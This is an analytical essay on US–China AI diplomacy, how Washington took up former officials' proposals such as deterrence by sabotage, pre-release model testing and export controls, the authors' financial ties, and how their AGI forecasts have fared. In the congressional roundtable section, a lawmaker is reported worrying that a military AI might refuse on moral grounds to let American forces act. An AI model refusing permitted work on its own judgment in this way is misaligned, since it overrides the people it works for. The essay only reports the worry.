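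The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both countries had agreed to use the term. China called them an "AI Dialogue" in its announcement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean the two governments have begun to negotiate over superintelligence in the sense that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use.

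They also disagree about where the talks should lead. Two days after the summit, China's foreign ministry said that it wanted to continue the dialogue but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said AI must remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

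Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign datacentres. Xiao had asked both governments to avoid this kind of timing. The presidents met anyway, so Beijing apparently doesn't require relief from the controls before it will talk, though it may still require relief before it makes major concessions.

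Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On his account, the 2024 promise now extends from nuclear weapons to all major military actions. But he described the agreement in a television interview, and human involvement is a weaker condition than human control, since an officer who approved a machine's list of targets in 20 seconds would arguably be "involved".

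Unofficial talks have continued throughout. CISS has held at least twelve rounds of its US-China dialogue on AI and international security, and Chinese and American scientists also meet through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Xiao warns that direct contact is getting harder because researchers fear taking part could cause trouble with later travel or academic exchanges. She wants meetings in third countries or online, where specialists can disagree without political consequences. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

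## How Washington received the proposals, 2024 to 2026

While American and Chinese officials were negotiating, the former officials' proposals were circulating in Congress, the White House and the armed forces. Hearing transcripts and executive orders can show whether the government took up an idea, but rarely where it came from.

### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, made 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and datacentre companies. The Pentagon would give AI equipment its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The recommendation includes no safety measures.

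All 12 commissioners, including former assistant secretary of defense Randall Schriver, voted to approve the report. They voted on it as a whole, so the result doesn't show how strongly each of them felt about AGI. The commissioners define AGI as AI that is as good as or better than people in every cognitive domain and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are two different standards, so it isn't clear what the project would have to build.

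In February 2025 the commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues and urged them to assume that China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, without saying whether anyone could control it.

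The commission's evidence gave the proposal little support. The chapter behind it, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), puts the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cites an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. The Chinese plans it describes are mostly about industry and military uses. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and adviser to the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the report mentions AGI only in recommending that the United States build it. The chapter also refers to a nonexistent model, "ChatGPT-3".

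Kuiken's argument needs less evidence because it is about preparing for a surprise. DeepSeek's R1, released two months after the report, partly proved him right. But it also showed how quickly a rival could catch up, which made a crash programme less likely to produce a lasting lead.

By early March the idea seemed to be gaining support. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project", according to Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their paper that week. They argued against the commission's concrete plan, which had an obvious gap because it didn't consider how China might react. They wrote that such a project assumes rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide".

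The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has since paid more attention to the diffusion of AI. Its March 2026 research paper, *Two Loops*, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is mainly about Chinese factories, which collect valuable data as they use AI. It warns that China may gain an advantage this way even if controls on the chips used to train models succeed.

### Sullivan's warning on leaving office

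In January 2025, between the commission's report and the March paper, Sullivan made his own appeal to the incoming administration. With three days left as national security adviser, he called Axios to warn that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that he feared "the democratization of extremely powerful and lethal weapons", lost jobs and a flood of misinformation.

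Sullivan was most concerned that private companies, not governments, controlled the technology. He wanted "a new model of relationship" between them but didn't say what it should be. It might mean regulation and some government support, or something more ambitious. He also thought Trump should try to agree with Xi on a global framework for AI. He said he was not "an AI doomer", and he accepted the investor Marc Andreessen's point that a national security adviser should also want the world to run on American AI. That point became a large part of his essay with Feldman a year later.

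Sullivan's quoted words are milder than the column around them. The reporters, not Sullivan, wrote that the race makes the Manhattan Project seem tiny, and the phrase "God-like powers" comes from their paraphrase of him. They also reported that Biden's senior officials said with unusual bluntness in private that staying ahead of China mattered more than anything else.

### MAIM in Congress and the military journals

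The warmest praise for *Superintelligence Strategy* came from the Center for AI Safety's own advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Its executive director, Varun Krovi, calls the recommendations the "boldest, smartest, and most implementable approach yet" in the *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, so the statement is promotion and doesn't show how Washington received the paper.

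A June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), is better evidence. Sixteen members attended, eight from each party. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, told them that the United States was in two races with China. The first was a familiar contest for commercial and military advantage, which he said America should try to dominate. The second was a race to superintelligence, which Beall (2025) said "cannot be won – only survived".

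Beall's plan was to "protect, promote, and prepare". Protecting American technology and promoting its use largely match the March paper's sections on nonproliferation and competitiveness. Preparing meant talks with China and perhaps a treaty, if the two countries could verify it. Beall agreed with the paper that racing to superintelligence was dangerous but proposed a different remedy. He doesn't mention MAIM or threaten sabotage in his written testimony.

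The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that most of the hearing was rhetoric about democracies beating authoritarians, but that some members asked excellent questions about AGI. By April 2026, when members of a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI, anxiety about the technology was common in both parties. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, says the discussion "took a turn toward the existential". Members also raised various specific concerns that don't lead naturally to sabotaging a Chinese datacentre. One worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about fake pornographic images, and another that a military AI might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill.

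Military journals have also taken AGI seriously. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade and to disrupt strategic thought completely. The Modern War Institute had already published Rehman's critique of MAIM. Officers are evidently reading about the subject, but such articles express their authors' views and do not commit any armed service to a policy.

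### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He didn't mention superintelligence, but a Chinese official who had read the March paper could take this as the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, approved of the plan's main measures, including faster permits for datacentres, chip plants and power stations, support for open models, and exports of American AI to allies. But in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, Pethokoukis (2025) was troubled that the plan did not address AGI or superintelligence. He named *Superintelligence Strategy* and RAND's work as examples of the thinking it lacked, and wondered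 what "the Trump version of such plans" would look like.

### The order and the crackdown of June 2026

The government's next big step came after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Trump first delayed an order on advanced AI because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a slimmer version on 2 June.

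*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, is mostly about cybersecurity. It directs agencies to strengthen their networks and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can find and fix software flaws. The National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

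Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed approval before any foreign national could use them. Lawfare describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Although Americans could in theory still use the models, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* says the order amounted to a ban, because it was almost impossible to separate users by nationality and some of the people who had built the models were foreign. Hendrycks and his co-authors had warned that a secretive national project would lose many of its foreign researchers, and this order created a similar problem without such a project.

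Anthropic's models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. In early August the administration finished its testing framework but didn't publish it. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing, because no company can safely refuse a "voluntary" review after seeing what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-5.6 more widely supports his argument. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

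The table compares these policies with what the former officials, their co-authors and the commission had proposed.

| Proposal | Who made it | Government policy by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A national project to build AGI | US-China commission | Not in the 2025 plan or the 2026 order |
| Deterrence by threat of sabotage | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Not in either |
| Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Partly adopted, for closed models that are good at hacking |
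| Testing models before release | Kissinger and Allison | Adopted for the same models, formally as a voluntary measure |
| More power and datacentres | Buchanan and Collins | A central part of the 2025 plan |
| Spreading American AI abroad | Sullivan and Feldman | In the 2025 plan, but the 2026 export controls work against it |
| Talks with China on AI risk | Kissinger and Allison; Sullivan | Under way since September 2026 |

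The measures that look most like nonproliferation have a large gap. The White House framework exempts American companies' open models from government review, although terrorists can download those models too (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*).

The framework would also be a poor way to detect an intelligence recursion, the redline that Hendrycks and Khoja proposed. The government chooses models for their skill at hacking, not at AI research, and its early access is tied to a planned release, so a company could automate its research with models it never released. The order therefore addresses the hacking danger that Mythos had just revealed, but largely misses the danger of recursion, which MAIM was mainly meant to prevent.

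### Steven Cash and the objection to the president's language

Steven Cash, a former CIA officer and Senate staff member, runs The Steady State, a group of more than 400 former national security professionals. In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, The Steady State and Cash (2026) criticise President Trump for calling AI "superior intelligence". Cash argues that "artificial" describes something people made and can govern, while "superior" puts people below the machine. He thinks technology leaders encourage the same attitude when they describe AI as an independent force that humanity must adjust to.

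Cash's larger concern is who would govern AI. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Cash compares this to a priest's claim that he has a special right to deal with God on everyone else's behalf, and asks what becomes of a republic in which the people are supposed to be sovereign.

The essay's argument about vocabulary is weaker than its argument about presidential power. The White House named its talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and "super" doesn't rank people below machines as clearly as "superior" does. But the administration was already deciding in private when companies could release their best models. Conner, who agrees with Cash about presidential power, wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction on a release. He mentions two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act,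 as early attempts to address some of these problems. Most of the former officials' essays are about what the United States should do about China, and contain much less about how Congress or the courts would check a president who followed their advice.

### Influence or respectability

On one reading, the former officials changed opinion in Washington. An administration that had promised not to burden AI companies later reviewed their models before release, as Kissinger and Allison had recommended in 2023. Beall raised the danger of superintelligence with a committee that had met to discuss beating China. Pethokoukis, who generally opposes heavy regulation, held up Schmidt's paper as an example for the White House.

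On another reading, the books and essays lent respectability to views officials already held. Biden's advisers were determined to stay ahead of China before Sullivan and Buchanan published their essays. The second Trump administration adopted proposals that suited it, such as more power stations and exports, and left out the ones that would have restrained the United States. Former officials didn't lead its AI policy either. Axios' *AI+ Government* names the Silicon Valley figures David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan as its main architects, with influence later passing to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others.

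The timing of the 2026 measures supports this second reading. The June order came nearly three years after Kissinger and Allison called for testing, but only about two months after the Mythos announcement. Explanations for the action against Anthropic also have little to do with strategy papers. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that some people attribute the action to Anthropic sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company, while others see it as a continuation of Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon.

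The essays may still have affected what officials did once they were alarmed. RAND's planners expected AI policy to develop through a series of emergencies, and a government in a hurry tends to use ideas that are already available. Those ideas included testing AI before release and keeping advanced AI from foreigners. Drafts and internal memos might show whether anyone in the White House took these ideas from the former officials, but the administration hasn't released even the finished framework.

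## The authors' financial and corporate ties

Several of the people who advised Washington on AI had money or jobs in the industry they wrote about. Schmidt's ties are the best documented. He has invested in AI companies and military contractors, founded a drone maker and a datacentre company, and pays for a think tank that recommends AI policy. His critics think these interests have shaped his advice. That is hard to test, because he has so many investments that almost any AI policy would benefit at least one of them.

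### Schmidt's investments while he chaired official bodies

Schmidt kept investing in AI while he advised the government on it. In October 2022 CNBC reported, in a story reposted by Newsio, that he had invested in Beacon, a freight company that uses AI, five months after his appointment to the AI commission. According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, CNBC counted more than 50 AI investments that he and entities connected to him made while he led the commission. In May 2021, less than three months after the commission's final report, he joined a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, then a new company (Anthropic 2021).

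Two other investments had closer ties to the Pentagon. Innovation Endeavors, a venture capital firm that Schmidt co-founded, backed Rebellion Defense, which makes military AI software, and Duality Technologies, which works on encryption. In 2020 the Air Force chose Rebellion as one of the companies that could receive up to $950 million to help build a battlefield data network. That figure is a maximum and doesn't show what Rebellion earned. The Pentagon's research agency gave Duality a $14.5 million contract while Schmidt chaired the commission.

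Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) raised these cases in a letter to the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. The commission had asked Congress to double federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, while Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. She also quoted his claim that the commission had got one bill "modified by $200 billion". Warren asked whether the Pentagon had waived any ethics rules for Schmidt, and whether it had told any adviser to sell investments or stay out of a decision.

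CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken ethics rules or the law. The rule that Warren cites forbids advisers from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects their own finances. This wording fits a decision about one company's contract better than a recommendation to spend more on a whole field. Schmidt could therefore have obeyed the rules and still gained if Congress followed the commission's advice.

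*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), a post for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), reports that Schmidt's financial disclosure ran to 38 pages, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners, and that the government withheld all of it from a freedom of information request. EPIC had already sued the commission, and a court ordered it to open its meetings and records. Winters lists some of Schmidt's holdings that were public, including a 20 percent stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw.

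Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* similarly argues that Schmidt and his associates played a major role in shaping the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chipmaking, and that the law could benefit companies he had invested in. In a separate investigation, the group reports that the commission's staff were asked to help find people for Schmidt to meet on personal business. It also says he pursued business connections with China's AI industry while warning American policymakers about that industry.

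An investor with ties to Chinese AI would probably lose money if Washington cut that industry off, so the Chinese connections don't fit the simplest version of the argument. Using public staff for private meetings would be improper whether the investor stood to gain or lose.

Conservatives have criticised Schmidt too. *Eric Schmidt Inc*, a report by the Bull Moose Project, accuses him of building an "oligarch-style empire" to influence public policy.

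### The drone companies

Schmidt started a drone company called White Stork in 2023, after meeting Ukrainian officials. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine*, he meant to build attack drones, but the Ukrainians told him they more urgently needed something to stop Russia's Shahed drones. The company became Project Eagle in February 2024 and Perennial Autonomy in 2026.

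Schmidt had already founded a drone maker when he and Milley urged the government, in August 2024, to support dozens of small ones. Directly after that recommendation, they disclose that Schmidt has long invested in defence technology companies. The placement is good because readers learn of his interest just as they reach the advice it might affect. But calling him an investor suggests someone with shares in other people's businesses, and Schmidt had founded a company that made the kind of product he was telling the Pentagon to buy. The magazine's author note describes him as chair of SCSP, the think tank he funds, and a former head of Google.

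Perennial has since benefited from the Pentagon's turn to cheap drones. In May 2026 it won a three-year contract for counter-drone systems worth up to $500 million, according to the military's announcement (Scher 2026, *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract*). That maximum is nearly half the size of the $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program. In the autumn the Pentagon ordered 8,000 attack drones from Perennial, which had come first in the programme's long-distance test (Terrill 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*). The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family* still described Schmidt as a backer of Perennial.

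The order for 8,000 drones is weak evidence of favouritism, because the Pentagon bases the size of each order on how companies rank in the tests, and a rival, Neros, got an order for 14,000. The larger counter-drone contract came from a different office and wasn't part of that competition.

In October the Army explained how Perennial's interceptor drone, Merops, had become a "program of record", an established programme with its own place in the budget. Newdick (2026) reports in *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* that this took 142 days. Milley and Schmidt had complained about ten-year buying cycles, and the Army was now doing roughly what they had asked, with a drone from Perennial, the company Schmidt had founded.

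Merops may also be a good purchase, even if an author makes money from the advice. C4ISRNET (2026) reports the Army secretary's estimate that a Merops interceptor costs about $15,000, while a Shahed costs between $30,000 and $50,000. At those prices the Army could fire two at every Shahed and spend no more than the attacker. In the Iranian attack that Milley and Schmidt described, the defenders spent about 20 times as much as Iran.

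Schmidt has another drone business, Swift Beat. In July 2025 he signed an agreement as its chief executive to supply Ukraine with drones at cost, including hundreds of thousands that year, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025). He wouldn't profit directly from these sales, but a company that tests its drones in a war will find it easier to sell them elsewhere. United24 Media traces Swift Beat to an Estonian parent company whose sole beneficiary is Schmidt, and says it once used the name White Stork. Inside Unmanned Systems uses that name for Perennial's predecessor. Because the names have changed so often, readers learn very little from a general statement that Schmidt invests in defence.

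### Rockets and datacentres

In March 2025, the month *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Schmidt became chief executive of the rocket company Relativity Space after buying a controlling interest, according to Fortune (2026). Some months later he co-founded Bolt Data & Energy, which plans to build datacentres in West Texas and the power stations to run them.

Blum (2026), in *Google ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business*, reports that Bolt has raised $150 million, a third of it from the company that owns the land. Bolt would start with natural gas and eventually aims for 10 gigawatts, a fifth of the new power that Anthropic thinks American AI will need by 2028. Schmidt names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Genesis Mission, a White House science programme, among the possible customers.

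Schmidt told Blum that energy is the main constraint on AI and that America must solve the problem to stay competitive. The Revolving Door Project records that he also told a House committee that the industry needs energy "in all forms" and needs it quickly. Buchanan and Collins argue for more energy too, so the case doesn't depend on Schmidt, but when he makes it to Congress he is also describing the market for his own company.

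### Wang, Hendrycks and the others

Wang was running Scale AI, a defence contractor, when he signed the March 2025 paper, which warned against a race to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Wang had told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, six weeks before signing the paper, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to the new president that read "America Must Win the AI War".

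The two positions are compatible, because *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that America compete in everything except superintelligence. But the advertisement is closer to Scale's commercial interest, since a government trying to win an AI war would probably buy more from military AI companies. Wang later moved to Meta, which develops advanced models. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety and has advised AI companies. All three authors therefore had ties to the AI industry, and they wanted states to be able to sabotage its largest projects.

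Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, helped to create the chip controls that the company wants to tighten. Transformer, citing Wired, also names Jason Matheny and Tarun Chhabra among the people behind them. Buchanan's role at Anthropic can't explain his support for the controls, because he worked on them in government before he advised the company. Anthropic may have wanted advice from someone who already agreed with it.

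Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board. That is a closer tie than most advisory work, because directors share responsibility for what a company does. Mundie's tie is older and comes from his career at Microsoft, which has since invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Flournoy had advised two of the companies she praised in her 2023 essay. The author note on Milley's essay with Schmidt lists Milley's visiting professorship at Princeton and fellowship at Georgetown, and neither university would gain much from a larger market for drones.

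### Who pays for the institutes

Schmidt is the chair and main funder of SCSP, a subsidiary of his family's private foundation, according to Fortune (2025). In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, his statement to a Senate forum, he introduced himself as SCSP's founder and described it as nonpartisan and nonprofit. A body that depends on one donor can still be both. In a January 2025 memo, SCSP said it expected the next level of AGI within the year. Schmidt also held a stake in a company trying to build it.

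The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz has funded both research on how governments should handle AGI and companies that hope to build it. The foundation he backs, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is mainly concerned with global catastrophes and has given money to RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It also once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Moskovitz himself invested in Anthropic in the same 2021 round as Schmidt.

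RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) states that operating income and philanthropic gifts paid for the work. It doesn't name the donors, but it links to a public list of them.

That paper is also evidence against a crude version of the funding argument. Transformer includes RAND and CSET in a cluster of organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking as officials were coming to believe that the first country to reach AGI would dominate. Yet this RAND paper says that national security circles are training for the wrong race, and other RAND researchers have criticised MAIM and considered a moratorium. The donors may have influenced the choice of subject more than the conclusions. Without gifts from people worried about AGI, RAND would probably have written much less about it.

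Transformer discloses in the article that it gets most of its funding from the same foundation. The article criticizes ideas the foundation's grantees helped to spread.

### How AI companies sold Washington a race

Transformer argues more broadly that companies promoted the idea of a race with China because it helped them get what they wanted. Its earliest example involving AGI is from 2017, when Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration on its AI plan mentions China more than 30 times, including as a reason to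 relax copyright rules on training data.

Vanian (2020), in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, reported that Schmidt called for billions more in federal research money at an event while he chaired the Defense Innovation Board. Vanian wrote that Schmidt and some politicians seemed to be stoking fears of China to make the spending look urgent, and mentioned Schmidt's large holding in Google's parent company. A speaker from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) at the same event wanted $25 billion a year.

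The dispute over export controls best supports Transformer's argument. Anthropic says America must restrict chip sales to stay ahead of China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies accept that there is a contest, but each favors the policy that suits its business, since the controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and reduce Nvidia's customer base. Accepting that America is in a race with China therefore gives an official very little help in choosing a policy, and a company's financial interests are a better guide to what it will recommend than its belief in the race.

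It is harder to show that officials believed in the race because companies told them to. Transformer points out that Beijing's main AI plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that the Chinese government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project. This is good evidence that American officials misread China, but they could have done so without lobbying, and DeepSeek's success gave them another reason to worry. Transformer also accepts that some who talk of a race sincerely believe in it.

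### Whether the advice follows the holdings

If Schmidt's investments determined his advice, his recommendations should consistently favour them. Of the six below, only three clearly do.

| Schmidt's recommendation | Related interest | Whether it suits him |
|---|---|---|
| Double federal spending on AI research (2021) | Investments in many AI companies | Yes |
| Support dozens of small drone makers (2024) | Founder of a drone company since 2023 | Yes, very directly |
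| Produce more energy for AI | Bolt, co-founded in 2025 | Yes |
| Reject a Manhattan Project for AGI (March 2025) | Early investor in Anthropic | Unclear |
| Deter any state from an intelligence recursion (March 2025) | Early investor in Anthropic | No |
| Stop fixating on AGI and spread existing AI (August 2025) | Anthropic, drones and datacentres | Mixed |

His opposition to a Manhattan Project may be consistent with his own financial interest. The US-China commission's version would have given AI companies multiyear contracts, which an investor would welcome. But a project that took over the leading laboratories, or competed with them for staff and chips, could have made his shares worth much less.

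MAIM is a better counterexample. If states enforced it, Anthropic could never fully automate its research without inviting sabotage, and its datacentres would become targets. It is hard to see how an investor in the company would gain from that. The August op-ed conflicts with some of his financial interests, because doubts about AGI weaken the case for investing in companies like Anthropic and the datacentres they rent. But it also benefits him, because a country more focused on applied technology will probably buy more drones.

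The drone essay offers better evidence, because Milley had already written alone on the same subject in 2023. Only the essay he wrote with Schmidt discusses venture-backed companies and help for startups, so the advice that most favours Schmidt's business probably came from Schmidt. He may have added it because of his financial interests or because it is the subject he knows best, and this comparison can't show which.

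Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay in 2024 predicting a contest over AGI, then started a hedge fund based on that prediction. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He seems to have put money behind an opinion he already held. Schmidt, by contrast, already had a financial interest in drones through White Stork, which he had founded, when he wrote about them with Milley. In either case, a financial stake gives a writer a reason not to change his mind.

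### What disclosure would settle

Defenders of these ties usually argue that people who understand AI tend to have worked or invested in it. CNBC notes that Congress's commission was by design a group of industry participants. Without them, it would have known less about what AI could do. Schmidt also learned things from his drone company that he couldn't have learned at a think tank, such as the Ukrainians' need for interceptors. He told Fortune that he keeps working because he feels a responsibility to shape AI.

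This is a good reason to let people with ties advise the government and write essays, but it doesn't justify keeping those ties vague. Stating in the 2024 essay that Schmidt founded a company that makes drones would not have reduced his knowledge of them. One sentence would be enough to name the company, the author's role and the date. For official bodies, Warren has proposed that agencies publish ethics and recusal information for every advisory committee member.

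Those records could settle what Schmidt owned when the commission made each recommendation, whether anyone told him to step aside, and whether he did. They wouldn't show whether he would have given different advice without the investments.

They also would not show whether the advice was good. Readers can often judge that themselves, for instance by comparing the price of an interceptor with the price of a Shahed drone. They have much less evidence to judge by when an author predicts how soon AGI will arrive or relies on AI companies' claims about their own systems, as Schmidt did in TIME when he cited Anthropic's account of a cyberattack. An undisclosed stake matters most in those cases, because readers have to take so much on trust.

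## How the forecasts have fared by December 2026

By December 2026, several of the dates these authors had given had passed. Schmidt's forecast about mathematics came true, but most of the predictions about jobs, armies and the contest with China came true late or not at all. The most important dates, those for AGI and superintelligence, fall between 2028 and 2031.

### Which claims have a date

Some of the best-known statements can't be wrong, because they set no deadline. *The Age of AI* gives no year for AGI. In their August 2025 op-ed, Schmidt and Xu call the date uncertain and advise Silicon Valley not to fixate on superhuman AI. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), AI has since become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. That makes the advice look badly timed, but Schmidt and Xu never said such a system wouldn't appear by 2026. SCSP's memo did set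 a deadline, the end of 2025, for "the next level of AGI", but the memo's scale has so many levels that almost any advance could count.

Scoring a forecast fairly means using the author's own words, counting from the day of the statement and allowing until the latest date in any range. Schmidt said in April 2025 that AGI would arrive within three to five years, so his deadline is April 2030.

Goals, such as the "AI-ready" military that Schmidt and Work wanted by 2025, differ from forecasts. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion, as Marine Corps Times (2021) reported. Comparing actual spending with that target would show whether Congress took the advice, not how well the commissioners could predict events.

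It also helps to judge forecasts of what AI can do separately from forecasts of its effects. Aaronson, a computer scientist, treated hundreds of new AI proofs as a historic event, but wrote in the same month that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). He expects uses to follow once people understand the ideas. A forecaster who correctly predicted the proofs could therefore still be wrong for years about their effects.

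### What AI can do

Most of Schmidt's dated predictions come from one talk in Washington on 10 April 2025. Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year* reports three of them: AI would replace most programmers within a year, AGI would arrive within three to five years, and superintelligence would arrive within six. A longer transcript, *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, adds a fourth, that within a year there would be AI mathematicians "at tippy top of graduate math programs".

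Schmidt's forecast about mathematics has come true. In the summer of 2025, the best models matched the world's strongest high-school students. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share fully solved at 63 percent, with special cases solved in another 27 percent. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 percent of them, at a cost of perhaps $100 to $1,000 per result. djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December, when the previous record for a whole year was four. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved on 20 November. No graduate student has a comparable record. The most impressive results came in the months after Schmidt's deadline of April 2026, but a delay of that size hardly matters.

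His forecast of AGI is still open. In the talk, he defined AGI as a system as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker and politician. By late 2026 there was a good case that AI matched the smartest mathematician. The other comparisons are harder to judge, partly because there is no agreed way to rank politicians, for example, by intelligence.

Two forecasters debated a similar question in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50 percent, that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge. Schmidt's window runs to April 2030, so on their views his forecast deserves somewhat better odds.

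The deadline for Schmidt's forecast of superintelligence, which he described as computers smarter than "the sum of humans", is April 2031. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

By contrast, the commission's draft of January 2021 described breakthroughs in more general AI as "decades away and in no way guaranteed". Taken literally, this forecast would be wrong only if AGI arrived before about 2041, but it already looks too cautious. When the commissioners wrote it, the leading models could barely do arithmetic. Less than six years later, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century.

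Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang gave no date for an intelligence recursion, so there is no forecast to score, but the evidence on it affects every date for superintelligence. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the laboratory credited its newest model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. Less than two months later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

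The two statements conflict less if "recursive self-improvement" just means that AI helps to build its successors. Schmidt used the phrase even more loosely in April 2025, when he applied it to research groups in which AI generated 10 to 20 percent of the code. By that standard, it had begun before he made his forecasts. *Superintelligence Strategy* sets a stricter standard, that AI does the research without people, which DeepMind had not met as of October 2026.

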